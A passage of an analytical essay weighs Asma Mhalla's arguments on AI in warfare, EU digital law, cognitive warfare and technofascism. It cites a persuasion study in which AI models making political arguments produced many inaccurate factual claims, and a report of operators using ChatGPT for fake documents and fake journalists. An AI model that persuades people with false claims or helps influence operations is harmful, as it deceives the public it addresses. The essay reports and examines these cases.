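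AI's role in the strike is still disputed. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision.

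Outdated information can kill civilians without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on old maps. Minab therefore does not prove that a machine made the fatal mistake. But it does show that Mhalla has reason to fear speed, because an army that attacks hundreds of targets in half a day has less time to find the one wrong entry in its files. De Roucy-Rochegonde sees in Minab people's tendency to trust machines too much.

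There are also reasons to doubt that hyperwar has arrived. De Roucy-Rochegonde sets out the case for continuity, noting that soldiers in Ukraine fight over trenches much as they did in 1916, and that armies already used field telegraphs and radar to try to see and strike first. CIDOB's *Más información, menos decisión* (2025) adds that AI can slow decisions by flooding commanders with data. This complicates Mhalla's account but does not make it more reassuring, because an overwhelmed commander also loses the ability to judge.

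The most important gap in the evidence is that nobody has yet seen a war between two armies with similar AI. Hyperwar would be most dangerous if two such armies each sped up to keep ahead of the other. As de Roucy-Rochegonde notes, Russia lags behind Ukraine and its allies in military AI, and Iran could not respond in kind.

Fully autonomous weapons would remove the human decision to fire. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone manufacturer revealed that such systems had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. Mhalla told the committee in 2024 that she could not see why the United States or China would accept more than general guidelines on these weapons. Thibout thought that humanitarian law already provided a fairly strong framework, although it left open who would be responsible for an unlawful attack. Mhalla also asked whether France had put itself at a disadvantage by declaring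 in 2021 that it would neither make nor use such weapons. The French army now expects its first robotic combat unit by the summer of 2027, with ground robots and drones that can carry out missions on their own. The unit would break France's 2021 commitment if its weapons fired without a human decision.

### Europe's digital laws

Mhalla told Politique Internationale that Europe got off to "a very late start" because it had long relied on declarations of principle. She welcomed the newer laws that limit the power of platforms but found regulation "too siloed", with separate rules for related problems. Europe was late if one counts from the rise of the large platforms, but it was early compared with other governments. One deputy at the 2024 hearing described its AI law as the first of its kind in the world.

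The most relevant of these laws are the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act. The DSA makes online platforms deal with illegal content and explain their moderation decisions. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment and policing. Those duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

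A week before EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval, Mhalla told the Assemblée nationale that she supported the law's defence of fundamental rights and its attempt to set a standard that other countries would follow. But she found the text rigid and likely to become bureaucratic, and said that it hardly dealt with the threat to democracy apart from requiring AI-generated content to carry labels, which people can remove or falsify. That last criticism undersells the law, which also bans some forms of manipulation. Thibout worried that its exceptions for live facial recognition were broad enough for governments to abuse.

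Her complaint about silos has held up better. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) finds that the AI Act leaves military and national security AI largely unregulated, and that the DSA covers AI harms on platforms but misses standalone chatbots. The military gap is especially relevant to Mhalla's argument about dual-use technology, because a company can sell similar software to a hospital and an army, and the law will regulate only the sale to the hospital. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) also wants the EU's digital laws to work together better, partly to answer critics who call them bureaucratic.

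Enforcement is a separate weakness. In *L'avenir du technofascisme* (Missika and Verdier, 2026), the journalist Olivier Tesquet calls the AI Act nearly harmless but says the DSA has made some action possible. *Digital sovereignty is not achieved by copying*, an interview from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Greens, praises both laws but blames the European Commission for lacking the will to enforce them. American pressure makes enforcement harder. The French foreign policy institute Ifri (2026) describes a US campaign against the EU's digital rules and advises Europe to hold firm, because any retreat would damage its credibility. Three months later, the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

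### Working with the companies

Dependence on American technology limits how firmly Europe can act, and Mhalla does not think Europe can escape it soon. She told the deputies that complete sovereignty was an illusion and that France would have to work with the American giants while keeping control of its most sensitive data. Even Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, has foreign investors and uses American cloud providers. She wanted the state to map its strengths, stop scattering its money and become indispensable in a few fields, as Israel has done in cybersecurity. *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (Puel, 2026) recommends a similar course between total independence and submission.

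Thibout gave a reason for her caution. In 2006 France launched Quaero, a search engine meant to compete with Google, and it failed badly because Google had decades of publicly funded research behind it. But he judged French policy more harshly. He said governments wanted to attract American investment and hoped never to quarrel with the companies or with Washington, and were not seriously seeking sovereignty. Bourlanges summed this up as "they bring the technology and we bring Versailles", referring to the palace where France courts foreign investors.

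In the last chapter of *Technopolitique*, Mhalla discusses co-governance based on a wider, shared sovereignty and raises the possibility of treating Big Tech as public infrastructure. Governments usually require infrastructure such as railways and power grids to provide fair access and continuous service, and sometimes they own it. European governments could impose such duties on an American company's cloud subsidiary in their territory, but they could not take over the parent company. If Thibout is right about the companies' loyalty, they also could not count on the parent to keep serving them against the US government's wishes.

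A related problem with co-governance is that a company can help write rules that its rivals and users must live with, and Mhalla herself describes these companies as instruments of American power. She advised the deputies to decide first what kind of society France wants and only then ask which technologies would help. That lets elected politicians set the goals, but it gives them little bargaining power. They could gain more by joining with other dependent countries. The law professor Alberto Alemanno notes that Canada, Japan and South Korea face the same difficulties as Europe, and suggests alliances that could include protection for supply chains (Feltri, 2026, *Alberto Alemanno*).

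## From citizens as soldiers to technological totalitarianism

Mhalla advised the deputies on what governments should do, while the subtitle of *Technopolitique* concerns the people who use the technology. Her citizen-soldier is an ordinary user who, willingly or not, becomes a target or a relay in a conflict over how people think.

### How a user becomes a soldier

The process starts when a company, a party or a foreign government uses micro-targeting. The platforms then reward quick reactions, because a network funded by advertising gains when people respond, and people respond fastest to what angers or frightens them. Mhalla told Politique Internationale that users should resist "impulse capitalism", a term she takes from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, and avoid gorging on information.

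Politicians and states exploit these reactions. According to Pirić's review of *Cyberpunk*, Mhalla thinks that social networks deepen polarisation through emotional manipulation and that leaders use it to win votes. Her examples are TikTok, X and YouTube, where podcasters such as Joe Rogan helped spread the ideas of Trump's movement during the 2024 campaign. Finally, users who share an angry video with friends distribute it for free and lend it some credibility, perhaps without knowing who made it.

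"Soldier" is a loose word for a citizen who reposts a video. Soldiers usually know which side they serve, and the laws of war allow the enemy to shoot at them, which nobody would accept for such a citizen. The metaphor could also hurt Mhalla's own cause, because a government that sees its citizens as combatants has an excuse to treat what they write as a security matter.

### Cognitive war, propaganda and disinformation

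Propaganda promotes a cause, sometimes with true statements, while disinformation consists of deliberate falsehoods. Both are meant to change what people believe. Cognitive war uses both, among other means, but goes further. In the foreword to a NATO research volume, General Philippe Montocchio described it as influencing how people think and, ultimately, how they act. In *Cognitive warfare*, the cognitive scientist Bernard Claverie (2025) describes operations that corrupt an adversary's thinking and ability to make decisions.

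Mhalla worries most about floods of contradictory stories. Unlike a forged letter from a ministry, which works by being believed, such a flood can succeed even if readers believe none of it, because they may stop trying to find out what happened. Pirić reports that she treats disinformation as one link in a longer "cognitive value chain" and expects constant contradiction to leave people disoriented and nihilistic. Christian Sautter, a former French finance minister, and Catherine Cadou call "saturation" the key word of Mhalla's second book. In *Cyberpunk et si beau livre* (2025), they summarise Mhalla as saying that people crave an endless stream of information and images that leaves them too stunned to sort or compare anything.

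This distinction makes the claim harder to test. Researchers can count how many people saw a forgery and ask who believed it, but to show that a campaign damaged people's judgement, they would have to measure that judgement before and after. Mhalla also stretches the military concept, which assumes a hostile actor. She applies it to a country's own platforms and leaders, some of whom may do the damage without intending it.

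### How much personal data add to persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the first step of her account on a large scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 AI models and then rated the statement again. The models were instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The researchers measured how far the models moved opinion by comparing these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

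To personalise the arguments, the researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on conversations that came with details such as age, gender and party. They also trained a model to pick the reply most likely to persuade each participant. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. Personalisation accounted for very little of this, adding 0.43 points on average and no more than one point with any method.

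Facts, or claims that looked like facts, worked much better. Models told to supply information and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals that reframed an issue in moral terms did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and persuaded people more than a short written message did. Such conversations are nearly the opposite of the rapid, emotional exchange Mhalla describes.

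The results are still worrying. More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the factual claims it produced were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Political persuasion by AI therefore doesn't require the resources of Big Tech, which weakens the case for Mhalla's focus on the largest companies.

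The experiments do not test part of her argument. The researchers assigned the issues, whereas a campaign can use personal data to choose whom to approach and about what. They also had far less information about each person than a social network holds, and they did not measure whether people passed anything on. Participants were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold such demanding conversations in ordinary life. The evidence therefore counts against the influence Mhalla attributes to micro-targeting, but not against the access it gives to selected people.

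### A false think tank and seven false journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that show how messages spread. The company had banned the ChatGPT accounts used in both.

The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These recruits did much of the centre's research in good faith. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts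 Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used it mostly to write reports to an unknown superior.

Some of the Russian falsehoods spread widely enough to provoke fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators also reported drawing a response from a member of the European Parliament. That claim is less certain, since the operators had a reason to exaggerate to their superiors.

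The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

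Stories in established media thus reached more people than posts from fake accounts. This fits poorly with a theory built around social networks, because the most useful relays were editors and research centre staff. The local researchers are still a good example of Mhalla's unwilling soldier. They served a foreign state without knowing it, although they had been recruited by a fake employer rather than provoked by an algorithm.

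OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, and it measured the reach of the two campaigns, not whether they changed opinions. It concluded that both closely resembled complex operations from before the AI era and that AI had made some of the work easier.

### Pausing, education and cognitive freedom

Mhalla puts much of her hope in users. Besides pausing for a few seconds before reacting, people need to learn how digital tools work, what they are for and how easily they can deceive, she told Politique Internationale. She worries that screens are displacing the written word in schools, and wants education to preserve the ability to learn, reflect and discern. She doubts screen limits and is wary of content moderation because moderators can be biased. She prefers people to rely on their own knowledge.

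These habits would help against an angry post from an unknown account, but less against the Iranian articles, because a reader who checked the source would have found a real publication. Only the editors could easily have discovered that the journalist did not exist. Pausing is also a poor defence against a chatbot that makes more than twenty factual claims in one conversation, as the most persuasive models did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

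Her larger goal is cognitive freedom, the ability to form one's own judgements without manipulation. In *Cyberpunk* she ties it to institutions, and Pirić reports that she regards journalism, the courts and universities as the first pillars of democratic defence. Sautter and Cadou quote her call for cafés, assemblies, art and free public courses, where people would meet in person and stop being an anonymous digital "one". She also wants Europeans to defend the right to speak, move and protest without surveillance.

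Cognitive freedom is easier to defend against surveillance than against manipulation. A court can order the police to stop tracking protesters, but protecting citizens from manipulation requires someone to decide where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. That person can be as biased as a moderator. The DSA's mandatory risk assessments partly avoid this problem because they concern a platform's design.

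### The argument of *Cyberpunk*

In her second book, Mhalla turns from users to the regime that might govern them. The book's title comes from a genre of science fiction, best known from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), in which giant corporations and the state have merged. Mhalla starts from fiction because she thinks the coming regime has no historical precedent.

She traces its ideas to accelerationism, the belief that people can overcome capitalism's crises only by speeding it up until the existing order breaks. The British philosopher Nick Land developed a right-wing version. The American blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wants a ruler with the powers of a chief executive, brought similar ideas to Silicon Valley. Mhalla believes that these ideas influenced the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, and Project 2025, a conservative programme for Trump's second term. The influence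 on Vance is better documented. Durand Folco (2026) notes in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme* that Vance acknowledged Yarvin's influence in a 2024 interview.

Trump gave these ideas a route into government when he brought Musk into the executive through the Department of Government Efficiency. Mhalla compares their alliance with the 1890s, when President William McKinley governed alongside industrial monopolies and raised tariffs. Sautter and Cadou accept the comparison, but they read Mhalla as saying that the earlier magnates wanted to get richer, while today's also want to sabotage the democratic values that stand in their way.

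Mhalla bases her use of the word "totalitarian" on Hannah Arendt, the German-American political theorist who wrote *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She takes from Arendt the idea of a movement that keeps widening its definition of the enemy and can never stop expanding. In Trump's America, she sees the "deep state" and the "woke" left attacked as the internal enemy, and she sees the expansion in Trump's claims to Greenland, Panama and parts of Canada.

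Arendt's work only partly supports Mhalla's argument. Arendt warned that people who can no longer tell fact from fiction are well suited to totalitarian rule, which is close to Mhalla's fear of saturation. But Arendt also considered terror the essence of such rule, and Mhalla describes a system that can largely do without it. This is a major change to the concept, and similarities in rhetoric and territorial ambition are not enough to justify it.

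### Parallels with historical fascism

Mhalla sees three features of historical fascism in the United States. The first is the fusion of party and state, which she finds in Project 2025 and its plan to dismantle the administrative state. The second is the worship of technology. She compares the accelerationists with the Italian Futurists around Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who glorified machines and speed. The third is collective humiliation. Defeated soldiers came home from the First World War with this feeling, and she thinks globalisation has produced a similar sense of loss today.

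The parallel with the Futurists is the most direct because, as Durand Folco points out, the investor Marc Andreessen invokes Marinetti's movement in his manifesto. The other parallels are weaker. Project 2025 began as a think tank's plan, and a plan for fusion does not show that fusion has happened. Many countries have lost industries and status without turning fascist, so humiliation is at most one cause among several.

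Mhalla calls the American case a simulacrum, the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard's term for a copy without an original, rather than a return of the 1930s. Trump, a former reality television star, imitates the language and symbols of fascism until they become a caricature. This helps explain why his politics can look both theatrical and threatening. But an immigrant faces the same deportation whether the fascism behind it is original or copied. In Mhalla's account, the system can also absorb opposition and sell it as a product. If it does this to all resistance, it is hard to see how the resistance she recommends could succeed.

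She sees a more lasting change behind the imitation. Her American distributor, Penguin Random House, summarises her view as saying that control now works through digital platforms, AI systems, cloud monopolies and the capture of attention more than through censorship or repression. Democracies could enter this new order without any formal break. Sautter and Cadou contrast it with Chinese surveillance of what people do. In Mhalla's account, mental conditioning leads people to accept their own servitude.

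The publisher's summary of the book bluntly tells readers that they will be "programmed". The experiments on persuasion do not support that word, because they measured influence, much of which faded within a month.

However, infrastructure can control people without changing their minds. The journalist Olivier Tesquet told Missika and Verdier, for example, that a police force that ends its contract with Palantir keeps its data but loses the means of making sense of them. Palantir also works with ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Mhalla discusses the use of ICE against protesters in Los Angeles. In that case, the digital system makes open repression more efficient but does not replace it.

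### After the break between Trump and Musk

Seuil published the book three months after the quarrel between Trump and Musk, and its summary called their alliance "chaotic". Mhalla also allowed for conflict. According to Sautter and Cadou, she warned readers not to wait for Big Tech and the Big State to tear each other apart over the ruins of democracy.

The break between Musk and Trump badly damages the thesis only if the thesis depends on the two men. The government still relies on private infrastructure, and in January 2025 Trump had also backed Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project led by OpenAI and Oracle, in which Musk was not central. But a thesis about infrastructure must also be falsifiable. If governments changed suppliers at reasonable cost, or courts forced companies and officials to obey, that would be evidence that no new regime had taken hold.

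After the quarrel, Mhalla kept her thesis but extended it to more tech leaders. The notice for her talk at the Citéphilo festival on 1 November 2025 described an alliance between a populist head of state and Silicon Valley's "techno-gurus", and raised the question of whether a form of technofascism had arrived or the world had already reached the next stage. In her September 2026 essay, Mhalla noted that AI industry leaders disagreed in public about how fast to continue, with Amodei wanting to slow down and Altman asking for more oversight. These divisions make it difficult to describe the industry as a single head.

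### Objections to the book

Pirić, who reviewed *Cyberpunk* for a Croatian political science journal, makes the most detailed case against it. She finds that totalitarianism remains a metaphor because Mhalla does not clearly connect Arendt's theory to present-day technology and politics. Mhalla also uses "postmodern fascism", "hypermodern fascism" and "neofascism" as if they meant the same thing. Pirić finds no criterion for telling them apart and no way to apply them in political analysis.

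She also objects that Mhalla merges separate movements. Yarvin's neoreactionaries, accelerationists, neofascists and Trump's supporters have different ideas, and Pirić thinks neoreaction now survives largely as a pose in marginal online communities. Durand Folco separates Trump's paleoconservatism, which favours tariffs, traditional values and isolation, from the technology elite's neoreactionary accelerationism. The distinction matters because the two groups can share enemies and still want different things. For example, tariffs that please Trump's voters can raise the price of data centre equipment.

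Pirić also objects that Mhalla presents American developments as universal, although Europe's institutions and history differ enough to require other models. She would have liked the book to explain how Silicon Valley moved from the optimistic libertarianism of the 1990s to its present reactionary currents, and how cyberpunk fiction influenced them. In her view, terms such as "totalitarian software" deepen the polarisation Mhalla criticises and leave less room for argument. She finds that the book works better as a philosophical essay on the spirit of the age than as an empirical study, though she recommends it as an introduction.

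Sautter and Cadou are warmer but still have mixed views, calling the book "annoying but indispensable". They dislike its short, punchy sentences and constant repetition of violent words such as "fascism", a style they think Mhalla borrowed from the political spectacle she denounces. They value her reading of Arendt, George Orwell and cyberpunk fiction, and her insistence that resistance is still possible. Their review is more a call to action than an examination of her evidence, so they answer few of Pirić's objections.

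Pirić herself partly defends Mhalla on the grounds that she is writing about a regime that is still forming, so she has to speculate and some looseness is understandable. This excuses uncertain predictions better than unclear terms. A writer who cannot know how a regime will develop can still say what would count as totalitarian and which signs to watch for. In *Behemoth*, published in 1942 while the Nazis were still in power, the exiled German political scientist Franz Neumann carefully distinguished the party, the army, the bureaucracy and industry as competing centres of power. Mhalla has good reason to claim less than Neumann, since he had nine years of dictatorship to study and she had only months of Trump's second term.

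### Totalitarianism or technofascism

Neumann's book also influenced Tesquet and the journalist Nastasia Hadjadji, whose *Apocalypse nerds* appeared in the same year as *Cyberpunk*. Durand Folco groups the two books as studies of technofascism. Mhalla encourages this grouping, since her TED talk, listed in Anghami's *La tech est (vraiment) devenue politique*, has "Technofascisme" in its title.

Hadjadji and Tesquet define technofascism more narrowly than Mhalla does. In their interview with Missika and Verdier, they describe it as the meeting of authoritarian libertarianism, which combines free markets with strict social hierarchy, and a president who governs in an increasingly fascist way. They treat fascism as a process that people can restart under new conditions. Mhalla sees the imitation of fascism as a sign that a different order is coming, a totalitarian one that works through infrastructure.

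Mhalla also sees more unity than Hadjadji and Tesquet do. Her two-headed Leviathan is one creature, while their "Behemoth" is made up of rival factions held together by common enemies. Tesquet says that nationalists such as Steve Bannon distrust most technology executives as opportunists but regard Peter Thiel as a true believer. Hadjadji adds that ideology often hides a simpler interest in defence contracts. Their account explains the quarrel between Trump and Musk more easily because it already includes rivalry between factions.

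The two accounts differ on the future of the state. In Mhalla's, the state seems to withdraw in order to control everything more effectively. Hadjadji and Tesquet expect private powers to break it up and compete with it for territory, while keeping its police and army. Durand Folco gives a small example from Texas. In May 2025, the residents of a village of about 300 people, most of them SpaceX employees, voted to turn it into a town called Starbase. Musk and his managers control the town, but it remains subject to Texas and US law.
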